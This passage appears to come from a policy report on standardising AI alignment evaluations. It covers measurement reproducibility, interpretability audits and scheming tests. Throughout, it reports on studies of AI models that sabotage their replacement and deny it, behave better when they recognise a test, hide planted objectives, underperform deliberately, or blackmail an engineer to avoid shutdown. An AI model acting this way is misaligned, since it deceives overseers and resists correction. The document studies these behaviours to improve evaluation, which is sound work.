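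This objection applies to much of the Code. Providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so one company could tolerate a rate of covert sabotage that another would consider reckless. Each must justify its criteria to the AI Office and include a safety margin, but the Code gives no figure for either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited, so it is also unclear how much the required processes achieve.

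Supporters can reply that a method standard has the same weakness. A pass on a prescribed scheming assessment is evidence of acceptable safety only if the assessment works and its pass mark is set correctly. An assurance case at least requires the developer to state why it thinks the evidence is sufficient, so others can dispute its reasons.

A standard that requires evidence without naming a method needs assessors who can dispute the developer's arguments. Checking whether a laboratory followed a fixed procedure takes less skill than judging a new argument about a model that the developer knows far better than the assessor does. In a comment that NTIA cites, the research organisation GovAI warned that only a few individuals and organisations have the expertise to audit the most advanced models. The Code generally requires independent outside evaluations, but a provider that searches early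 and finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one if it accounts for the added uncertainty.

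## What a test method must show before a standard can require it

Much of the disagreement so far is about whether a test is "ready", which NIST leaves to qualitative judgement. Laboratories that test coal or food can measure readiness. Several of them run a test on the same material and calculate how far apart the results are.

The usual guide is ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, a series of standards that national bodies publish in identical editions. Part 1 (BSI, 2023) covers general principles, Part 2 (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2021) explains how to compare laboratories, and Part 6 (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2003) explains how to use the results. ISO's newest edition of Part 2 (2025) lists only corrected typos, consistent subscripts and updated references as its main changes.

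### Repeatability and reproducibility

Part 1 divides accuracy into precision and trueness. Precision is how closely test results agree with one another. Trueness is how closely the average of many results agrees with the true value, or with an accepted reference value. A bathroom scale that shows 70.0, 70.1 and 70.0 kg for someone who weighs 65 kg is precise but not true.

Precision depends on what the testers hold constant. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same person repeats the test in one laboratory, with the same equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement between results from different laboratories, each with its own staff and equipment. Results vary least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions.

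The definition of "reproducible" in the EU's Code of Practice is closer to what ISO 5725 calls repeatability, so a developer could meet it even if no other laboratory had tried the test.

### How an inter-laboratory study works

The organisers send samples of the same material to multiple laboratories, and each laboratory follows the written method to test its sample several times. The organisers usually include several materials, from low to high levels of whatever the test measures. For a scheming assessment, the materials would be AI models, perhaps one that rarely sabotages its replacement and another that often does.

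Repeated tests have to be independent. An operator who remembers the first result may let it influence the second, so Part 2 suggests disguising the samples if this is a concern. In a scheming assessment, the organisers could mix transcripts from several models without telling the scorers which model produced each one.

AI models have one advantage over coal, because every copy of a model's weights is identical, whereas a batch of coal can be uneven. But laboratories that use the model through the developer's online service depend on the developer not to change it. If the developer updates the model during the study, any resulting change in the results will look like disagreement between laboratories.

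ISO wrote the basic procedure for methods that are already standardised and in regular use, but Part 2 also allows its use for preliminary estimates of other methods' precision. A committee could therefore run a preliminary precision study while its project is on hold, before deciding what kind of document to publish.

The analysis treats each result as the sum of three quantities:

y = m + B + e

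Here y is one test result and m is the average over all laboratories. B is the laboratory's bias, meaning how far its own average lies from m, and e is the random error in that one test. The variation in B and the variation in e combine as follows:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Each s is a standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically lie from their average:

- s_r, the repeatability standard deviation, measures the spread of results within one laboratory.
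- s_L, the between-laboratory standard deviation, measures the spread of the laboratories' biases.
- s_R, the reproducibility standard deviation, measures the total spread when different laboratories each test the same item once.

### A worked example

Three laboratories each run a scheming assessment four times on the same model. Each assessment puts the model in 200 staged situations and gives one figure, the percentage in which it sabotages its replacement and then denies it. The laboratories' mean rates are 2%, 9% and 16%. Within each laboratory, the standard deviation is 2 points. (All the figures are invented.)

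The overall mean is 9%, so the three means differ from it by −7, 0 and +7 points. Their variance, the square of the standard deviation, is (49 + 0 + 49) / 2 = 49. A little of this is random error that remains after averaging four results, which is s_r² / 4 = 1. Subtracting it gives:

s_L² = 49 − 1 = 48

s_R² = 48 + 4 = 52

s_R = √52 ≈ 7.2 points

Part 6 converts this into a limit on the difference between two laboratories' results. Both results vary, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × s_R. If the results follow a bell curve, 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, and 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8. The limit here is 2.8 × 7.2, or about 20 percentage points. Two laboratories could report rates of 3% and 22% for the same model only because of the way they ran the test.

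If a standard sets a pass mark of 10%, the model passes at two laboratories and fails at the third, so its developer will avoid the third. Part 6 also has a formula for comparing one laboratory's average with a fixed value. For an average of four results, the margin is about 14 points. A laboratory would need a rate above 24% to conclude that the model exceeded the pass mark. It could never conclude that the model was below the pass mark, because even 0% is only 10 points away.

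Longer tests would hardly reduce the disagreement between laboratories. With 200 situations per assessment, chance alone produces a within-laboratory standard deviation of about 2 points. With 20,000 situations, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.2, but the limit on the difference between two laboratories would still be more than 19 points. The disagreement comes from what the laboratories do differently, such as how they word the email or score a partial denial.

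In an example in Part 2, eight laboratories measured the sulphur in coal. Their averages for one sample ranged from 1.61% to 1.72%. The highest was about 7% above the lowest, whereas the highest sabotage rate in the invented example is eight times the lowest.

A poor result can still help the committee. Under Part 2, the panel in charge of a study asks whether conflicting results come from flaws in the method's description. If the email caused the conflict, the committee could reword it and repeat the study.

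The committee can also calculate how closely laboratories need to agree. Suppose it wants each laboratory to be right at least 95% of the time when passing a model that averages 5% across all laboratories and when failing one that averages 15%. With four assessments per laboratory, s_L would have to fall from about 7 points to about 2.9. That would give the committee a definite precision requirement for calling this test ready at this pass mark.

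Three laboratories are too few to establish this. According to Part 2's planning formula, an estimate of s_R from a study like the one above could be wrong by about 90%, compared with about 44% for ten laboratories and 21% for forty. Few organisations can run a scheming assessment, but Part 2 defines a laboratory as a combination of operator, equipment and site, so one institute with several independent teams could count as more than one laboratory. However, those teams may share software and habits, so their results may agree more closely than results from unrelated teams would.

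ISO 5725 doesn't fit alignment tests perfectly. It covers only methods that give a number on a continuous scale, which excludes a verdict of "scheming" or "not scheming". It also assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve. A sabotage rate cannot go below zero, so this assumption fails for the best AI models, whose rates should be close to zero. Statisticians would need a different statistical model for those rates.

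### Validity when nobody knows the right answer

Suppose the three laboratories agree to use the same email and all report 9%. Their result is reproducible, but the model may have sabotaged its replacement only because it treated the office scenario as a game. The test would then be invalid because it would not measure scheming.

Chemists can check a test method for sulphur on a reference material whose sulphur content they already know. Nobody has a model with a known natural rate of scheming, and measuring that rate would require the reliable test that researchers are trying to develop.

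Researchers can instead use models with planted faults, like the copies trained to hide harmful changes in the earlier assurance case. They mix these with clean copies, and testers who don't know which are which try to tell them apart. The results show the share of faulty models the test catches and the share of clean models it wrongly flags.

In the assurance case, the tests caught 17 of 20 faulty copies. With so few copies, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The example included no clean copies, so suppose the tests also flagged 2 of 20 clean ones.

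Even if both observed rates were exact, a flag would not show that a model is probably scheming. If 50 of every 1,000 models schemed, the tests would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. Only about three in ten flagged models would be scheming, so a standard that banned every flagged model would mostly ban models that were not. Nobody knows how many models scheme, so a flag is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of scheming.

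Researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of, so success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. But a test that misses most planted faults gives little reason to think it would find natural ones. A committee can therefore reject a test for performing badly on planted faults, but good performance is not enough to justify requiring it.

### When a test finds nothing

A developer may run a long test and see no sabotage at all. For *n* clean trials, the earlier equation for the highest rate p that a test can't rule out, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, has a simple approximate solution when p is small:

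p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is why the performance standard discussed earlier, with its limit of one case in 1,000 tasks, needed about 3,000 clean trials. If customers give a coding agent a million tasks a day, that limit could still allow a thousand acts of sabotage every day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that their conditions resemble real use, and that the testers notice every case of sabotage. For alignment tests, each assumption is doubtful:

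- The trials may be too similar. A laboratory might run 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the laboratory has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%.
- The model may recognise the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves well whenever it does so, and does so in 90% of 3,000 trials, only 300 trials are informative, and the upper limit is 1%.
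- The testers may miss some sabotage. If they notice 85% of cases, the upper limit after 3,000 clean trials rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 850.

Testers can easily correct for the last of these if they know their detection rate. The other two can make the limit wrong by a factor of ten or more, and running more trials of the same kind would not reveal the error. A standard that uses the 3/n bound should therefore require the laboratory to justify its choice of scenarios as well as report the number of trials.

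### What joint testing has found

Government AI institutes have begun to test AI agents together. Their international network published results from its third joint exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in detail. Participants came from the European Commission and eight countries, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They were more interested in the testing methods than in the models' performance. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, but not scheming.

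To test for leaks and fraud, Singapore's institute gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Other institutes helped translate the tasks and judge the transcripts. Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once, so the main tests cannot be used to estimate s_r or s_L, but they show how much the results depend on scoring.

Two more AI models judged the transcripts. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. For example, when some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human judges failed them for partly complying, while some of the AI judges passed them. Human judges also disagreed with one another about whether the same behaviour was harmful.

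The AI judges were usually more lenient. If all the disagreements went in the same direction, then even at the lowest disagreement rate, two laboratories scoring identical transcripts, one with people and the other with a model, could report pass rates 15 points apart. A procedure that specifies the tasks but not how to score them would therefore be incomplete.

The exercise also had validity problems. In some harmless tasks, an agent failed the safety test if it couldn't operate the tools, so the pass rate partly measured competence. Some agents simply copied out a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The scoring rules would count that as a pass, although the agent may never have recognised the text as an instruction. Agents sometimes noticed they were in a simulation.

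Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two other models on two sets of hacking tasks. They began with a shared baseline of ten attempts per task, then each varied different settings. The choice of task set affected success most. Changing the prompt or removing individual tools had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, lowered one model's success but not the other's, perhaps because the models had different limits on which words they could choose.

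A committee can learn from this kind of study which details a procedure has to fix. For these hacking tests, those would include the tasks and the settings that control randomness, while the prompt seems to matter less. The prompt may matter more in a scheming assessment, because a model's willingness to sabotage could depend on the wording far more than its skill at hacking does. Seah and colleagues also found that ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty, so a future exercise could use some of that computing time to compare laboratories.

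Each institute would have to run the same assessment several times on the same models, with its own staff and scorers, to get the figures that ISO 5725 calls for. Bisconti and Galisai also want laboratories to report how results vary between hardware configurations. They want the analysis to distinguish noise in the data, bias in the model and variation in the evaluation, so that a committee can see what it needs to improve.

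### What each kind of text would need

The evidence a committee asks for should depend on how much weight the text will carry. Reasonable minimums for an alignment test would be:

- A requirement needs a complete written procedure and a study with about ten laboratories or more, on several models. If there is a pass mark, s_R must be small enough for laboratories to agree on which side of it a model falls. The test should catch most planted faults and flag few clean models, with confidence intervals for both rates. The committee also needs evidence that models behave the same way in the test as in use, and a plan for repeating the study on new kinds of model. If the standard only requires developers to run the test and report the result, s_R can be larger, provided that they report it too.
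- A recommendation needs a procedure that at least two or three independent laboratories have followed, with preliminary estimates of s_r and s_R, even if these are large. The test should do clearly better than chance at telling faulty models from clean ones. The text should list the test's known failures and set no pass mark.
- An informative note needs an accurate description of the test, who has run it, what they found and where their results disagreed. If nobody has measured the test's reproducibility or checked its validity, the note should state this next to the description.

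## Whether interpretability findings can be checked by someone else

An interpretability audit produces a claim about what happens inside a model, for example that certain components cause it to flatter its graders. To check the claim, a second laboratory needs access to the model's internals and an exact account of what the first laboratory changed and measured. Even then the two may disagree, because small differences in method can change which components seem to matter. Blind tests, in which auditors search for a fault that someone else has planted, show more directly how often an audit gets the right answer.

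### How activation patching ranks components

Activation patching, the technique in the invented heart attack study, copies one component's activity from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt, which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted prompt, which it completes with "Rome". If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component probably carries information about the landmark. Researchers repeat the test for every component and rank the components by their effect. A common measure is the logit difference (LD), here the raw score for "Paris" minus the raw score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda scale it so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean result:

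effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The scores below are invented, and they treat all other words as a single word with a constant score of 3.

| Run | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" | Logit difference | Effect | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 72% |
| Corrupted | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 1% |
| Component A patched | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.375 | 4% |
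| Component B patched | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.25 | 9% |

Component A matters more when importance is measured by logit difference, but component B matters more when it is measured by the probability of "Paris". Two laboratories could run the same experiment and name different components as the most important only because they chose different measures.

Neither measure is always right. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most, partly because an increase of 2 in a word's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the score started. But they warn that a patch can improve the logit difference just by damaging the model, since the corrupted run already gives the wrong answer a high score. This may have happened with component A, because patching it lowered the score for "Rome" without changing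 the score for "Paris". They recommend calculating several measures, which takes little compute, and looking at each answer's score separately.

### The choice of prompt

The corrupted prompt determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "The Colosseum is in" for its Italian translation, which would locate the components that track the language of the prompt. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre would locate the components that deal with landmarks. If an auditor looking for flattery uses two prompts that differ in topic as well as in whether the grader's preferences are visible, some of the components the auditor finds may have nothing to do with graders.

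Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results of patching depend on how the input is corrupted. They had GPT-2 small, an early language model, complete sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Earlier researchers had worked out which components do this, including three that copy the right name into the answer. Patching missed most of the three when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of John. When they changed the first mention of each name instead, nearly every version of the method found all three. The results also depended on whether they replaced a name with another name or added random noise to it. In tests of factual recall on a larger model, noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as strongly as replacement did.

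Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying corrupted activity into a clean run to see what breaks. Suppose a model has two components that can each trigger sabotage on their own. An auditor who disables them one at a time will see no change, because the other still works, and might conclude that neither is involved. Copying either component's activity from a run with sabotage into a harmless run would trigger the sabotage and reveal that component's role. If sabotage requires both components, disabling either one would reveal its role, but copying only one would not. Real models have such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of the effect of disabling one.

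These experiments date from 2023 and 2024. A newer paper, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026), found a further limit. Patching components one at a time generally can't test whether one component's measured effect stays the same after another component changes. Explanations of how several components work together usually assume that it does. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, patching two components at once made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible.

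Their remedy is to measure a component's effect twice, before and after changing the other component. In the GPT-2 circuit that completes the John and Mary sentences, the effect they tested changed by a median of 2.6% of its typical size. On 24 new prompts, it also met size criteria they had fixed in advance. They call this result exploratory because a comparison with control components was unresolved. But the check is well defined, and they provide a checklist for reporting patching results, so a committee could use their work without deciding how much to trust patching in general.

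If a standard specified the prompts, the measure and the direction of patching, laboratories with access to the same model would probably get similar numbers. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts used, so an assessor could not infer from this agreement how the model behaves on other kinds.

### Two explanations of the same network

Some of the best evidence on whether outsiders can check interpretability findings comes from very small networks that learn a mathematical task. Any two ways of shuffling five cards, done one after the other, amount to a third shuffle. Mathematicians call a collection of operations like this a group. Researchers train a network to predict the result of combining two members of a group. The right answers are known exactly and the networks have only one hidden layer, so they should be about as easy to interpret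 as any network.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded from four lines of evidence that such networks turn each member of the group into a matrix, multiply the matrices and convert the product back into a member of the group. Stander and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the networks instead sort the members into families called cosets. If the members are card shuffles, one family might be all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. If the next shuffle moves the third card to the bottom, then the combined shuffle moves the top card to the bottom. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined shuffle. Both papers passed peer review, and Lan and colleagues use the contradiction between them as their main argument for better auditing.

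*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu et al., 2024) found that two earlier explanations of such networks had missed much of their internal structure, and proposed a fuller one that combines them. It tested the new explanation with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a minimum level of accuracy with less work than trying every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof gives no useful minimum. The proofs gave a useful minimum for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others turned out not to fit the explanation.

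An assessor can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, which most interpretability methods don't allow. But a proof needs an exact statement to prove. Accuracy at combining shuffles can be defined exactly, but nobody has an equally exact definition of having no hidden goal. The largest models are also vastly bigger than the networks that combine shuffles. If networks trained on the same task can work differently inside, a standard shouldn't let a developer reuse last year's interpretability audit for this year's model.

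Further research settled the dispute by finding what both sides had missed, but it took a third team and a better method. An auditor usually has to report before a product is released, and may not have time to wait for such research.

### When several explanations fit

A network's behaviour may not always have a single right explanation. Lan and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who argue that mechanistic explanations may be non-identifiable, meaning that several different circuits or descriptions match a network's behaviour equally well.

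Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It might check whether at least one switch is on and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might look separately for "only the left one" and "only the right one" and answer "yes" if it finds either. The two procedures always give the same answer, and more than one explanation can pass even tests that look inside the network. Lan and colleagues also mention theoretical work suggesting that some rules for matching an explanation to a network are so permissive that researchers learn little when an explanation passes.

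Rival explanations of a finding are a problem for an auditor only when they predict different behaviour. Suppose a model flatters people, either because it tries to please graders or because it agrees with anyone who states a preference. An auditor can tell these explanations apart by having an ordinary user state a preference when no grader is involved. A standard could require auditors to name the most plausible rival explanation and report a test that would distinguish the two. An explanation that nobody has thought of would be harder to deal with.

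### Readable features from a random network

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active "features" from a very long list. Researchers look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a label, such as "criticism of government". An auditor can then read the labels instead of millions of numbers.

Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models, and the usual quality measures were broadly similar. A readable label is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, because the feature may reflect patterns in the text that even a random network preserves.

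This is why Lan and colleagues want researchers to also run a method on a random model and confirm that it does worse. Assessors could easily verify that this was done. They also warn about features that fail to activate. A feature labelled "deception" may activate on most deceptive text but miss some cases that activate a more specific feature instead, so its failure to activate doesn't show that a model is being honest.

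Since then, some leading researchers have become less interested in complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. This change could help standards bodies, because it is easier to measure whether a tool helps with a defined task than whether somebody understands a network.

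### Auditing games

Auditing games are one way for someone else to check interpretability findings. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

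This result, from 2025, is among the best evidence for interpretability audits, because people who didn't know the answer found it. But it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained strong clues. Four teams are also too few to prove that access made the difference. If access had been irrelevant and one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team without access would still have been one in four.

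*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions another game from 2025, in which black-box access (inputs and outputs only) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. It also explains that such games are hard to use as a routine test because skilled auditors are scarce and a team can't play again once it has learned the answer.

### The 2026 benchmarks

AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent. Its 56 models each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model, then makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and succeeds if any is right. It audits each model 16 times with each set of tools.

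With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were all black-box ones with a second AI model to write varied prompts for them:

| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words | 51.6% |

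White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activity, did less well. They helped most with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. On those, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest by altering their internal activity, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3% because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed false leads.

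White-box tools sometimes provided the crucial clue. One model was subtly biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. When the agent saw sparse autoencoder features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. Heap and colleagues found the same kind of feature in random networks, but a label can be a useful lead even if it is poor evidence by itself. The agent did better still by prefilling with varied prompts, finding the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

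The tools may be more useful than the results suggest, because the agent often used them badly. It never tried the basic version of text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use their tools better. Even so, a standard would have to consider the auditor and the tool together, because a customer is paying for a conclusion, and a clue from the tool only contributes to one if the auditor follows it up.

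AuditBench has other limits as a guide for standards. All 56 models have a planted fault and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often it would report a fault in a clean model. The average success rate also ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type most resembles a model that developed a fault by itself. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) also calls it unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

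*Pando* (2026) tries to measure what white-box tools, which have access to a model's internals, add to what good questioning would find. Its models follow hidden decision trees and explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution, which estimates how strongly each part of the input influences the answer, helped most, while most other white-box methods didn't help.

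Models that mislead matter most when looking for hidden goals, so *Pando* is more encouraging for interpretability than a count of successful methods would suggest. However, a hidden decision tree is much more clearly defined than a goal a model might pick up in training.

A newer technique did better on one benchmark. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in ordinary English and another to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains much of the information in the activity. AI agents equipped with the technique outperformed the baselines when investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could also succeed without the model's training data, which addresses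 one doubt about the game with four teams. But the benchmark has only one misaligned model, compared with 56 in AuditBench. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a description can sound convincing and still be wrong.

### Interpretability in system cards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their technique helped diagnose problems during Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In some cases, its results suggested that the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They checked these findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and varied prompts. They also released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so other researchers can test the technique, but they can't repeat the findings about Claude without access to its internal activity.

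The alignment chapter of Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a white-box section. The chapter also covers automated behavioural audits, escapes from test environments and testing by UK AISI, according to the section list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Interpretability is therefore one of several kinds of evidence in the chapter. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is low, but complains that judgements about the company's risk categories are still "a function of vibes". Even if outsiders could reproduce every measurement, they might not be able to reproduce how Anthropic got from the measurements to its rating of low risk.

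The need for white-box evidence is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that his team at Anthropic used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

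Lindsey's team wants better tools for monitoring a model's internal activity. It also investigates incidents, including some in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey considers interpretability well suited to finding that out.

Supporters of early guidance can fairly say that standards bodies would be catching up with existing practice. But when a leading team sets aside its original long-term agenda within a year, a committee has reason not to write that agenda into a standard.

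Outside checks of developers' conclusions remain limited. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. They expect different terms in future. A review like this can find gaps in an argument, but it can't catch errors in measurements the reviewers had no chance to repeat.

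### Which uses could become standard procedures

The best candidate for outside checking is a probe with a stated error rate. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise one thing from a model's internal activity, for example that the model is giving a false answer when it has the information to give a true one. A standard could specify how to collect labelled examples and how many to hold back for testing, and could require the laboratory to set the threshold for flagging an answer before the test. If the probe catches 450 of 500 such false answers and wrongly flags 10 of 500 honest ones, its catch rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 2%. Several laboratories could build probes for the same model by the same procedure and compare their rates, as ISO 5725 requires.

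The standard would have to describe how to build and test a probe that detects lies, not supply a finished one, because models differ internally. It should also require developers to say how they will use the probe. For example, if it checked a million honest answers a day, a 2% false alarm rate would produce 20,000 false alarms a day. The developer would need a stricter threshold, which would make the probe miss more lies.

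Lan and colleagues warn that a probe may respond to something that only correlates with its target. This is tolerable in an alarm if the correlation holds in real use, but an auditor who wants to explain the model's behaviour also needs to intervene on the model, for instance by patching. The labelled examples are a bigger weakness. Researchers usually obtain false answers by instructing or training a model to lie, so, as with other planted faults, the stated error rate may not hold for faults that arise naturally.

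Auditing games could also become a standard test of auditors. An accreditation body could give each audit firm a set of unfamiliar models, some with planted faults and some clean, and publish how many faults the firm found and how many clean models it wrongly flagged. The body could start from the models, training data and software that Sheshadri and colleagues have released, but it would need new secret models because auditors could study the published ones. A good score would show customers that the firm can find faults, which nobody has to demonstrate at present, but it would not show that a customer's own model is safe.

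Activation patching is better suited to testing a specific claim than to searching a whole network for suspicious components, which involves too many choices to standardise yet. The auditor would name the component, prompts, measure and expected result beforehand, and a second team with access to the model could repeat the experiment. The standard could require all this of anyone who cites patching as evidence.

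Sparse autoencoders and written descriptions of internal activity are better treated as sources of leads than as findings. A standard could let auditors use either, but require confirmation by another method before a lead counts as a finding. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 roughly followed this rule.

Incident investigations differ too much for a standard to prescribe one method, but a standard could require developers to keep the exact model version, the prompts and enough of the surrounding system to rerun the incident. Without these, a second team cannot check an explanation of the incident.

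Certifying that a model has no hidden goals might be the use the public wants most, but it is the furthest from standardisation. With its best tool, AuditBench's agent missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, even though it was told that every model had one and was allowed ten guesses. An auditor who searches a model and finds nothing can report what the search covered and how often it finds planted faults, but cannot yet certify that the model has no hidden goals.

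## Whether scheming and alignment tests measure what they claim

Interpretability audits cannot yet rule out hidden goals, so developers still rely heavily on how a model behaves in staged situations. A model may rarely commit sabotage in these tests because it has no inclination to, because it recognises that it is being tested, or because its developer trained it on very similar situations.

### How testers build a scheming assessment

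Apollo Research, which specialises in research on scheming, has tested models from several developers since 2024. Meinke (2025) names three conditions for scheming in a talk on Apollo's early work, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. A model must pursue goals, understand its situation, and be able to conclude that deception would serve its goals. Testers therefore have to give the model something to gain from deception and a chance to deceive. The table applies this to the office scenario from earlier sections.

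| Part of the test | Office scenario | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The model works through a company's email and finds a message about its replacement. | The office may look staged. |
| Goal | The instructions tell the model to keep a project running at all costs. | The model may simply be obeying a strong instruction. |
| Opportunity | The model can edit the file that schedules the switch. | The model may miss the chance, or judge that someone would notice. |
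| Scoring | The tester counts runs in which the model edits the file and later denies it. | A confused answer may count as a denial, and a silent omission may not count at all. |

What a scheming test measures depends largely on the goal testers give the model. Apollo Research found in December 2024 that several leading models could scheme when testers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal, according to *Scheming research*, a list of its findings. That result shows an ability, but it is little evidence of how often the models would scheme without the nudge, which is what a customer wants to know. If testers leave the goal out, however, they may run thousands of scenarios in which the model has no reason to do anything wrong.

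These tests are also hard to score. Meinke separates covert subversion, in which a model takes a forbidden action and avoids detection, from deferred subversion, in which it complies for the wrong reasons, such as expecting more freedom later. A tester who counts forbidden actions will catch only covert subversion and would give a perfect score to a model whose subversion is deferred.

### What a low score can mean

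If the model sabotages its replacement in 1 of 200 runs, the tester has several explanations to consider besides good alignment:

- The model lacked the skill. Testers can check this by telling it to sabotage the switch and seeing whether it succeeds. Apollo tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for this kind of instructed sabotage in 2025.
- The model expected to fail or to be caught. Testers can vary how closely the office seems to supervise it.
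- The scorers missed some of the sabotage. The laboratory can slip known examples into the transcripts and count how many the scorers find.
- The developer trained the model on similar scenarios. Testers need scenarios that differ from the training in more than the wording.
- The model recognised the test and behaved better than it would in real work.

High misbehavior scores can also mislead. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In one scenario about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name should not affect a test of the model's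 own aims, so part of the score came from how the model read the story.

Kutasov and colleagues, however, trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training rather than dismissing it as an artefact. That training had consisted almost entirely of chat and hardly covered work with tools. The test exposed a real weakness, even if the blackmail rate was a poor estimate of how often Claude would blackmail anyone.

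### The 2025 study of anti-scheming training

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) describes the best-known attempt to reduce scheming, which OpenAI made with Apollo Research. They could not measure scheming directly, so they counted "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

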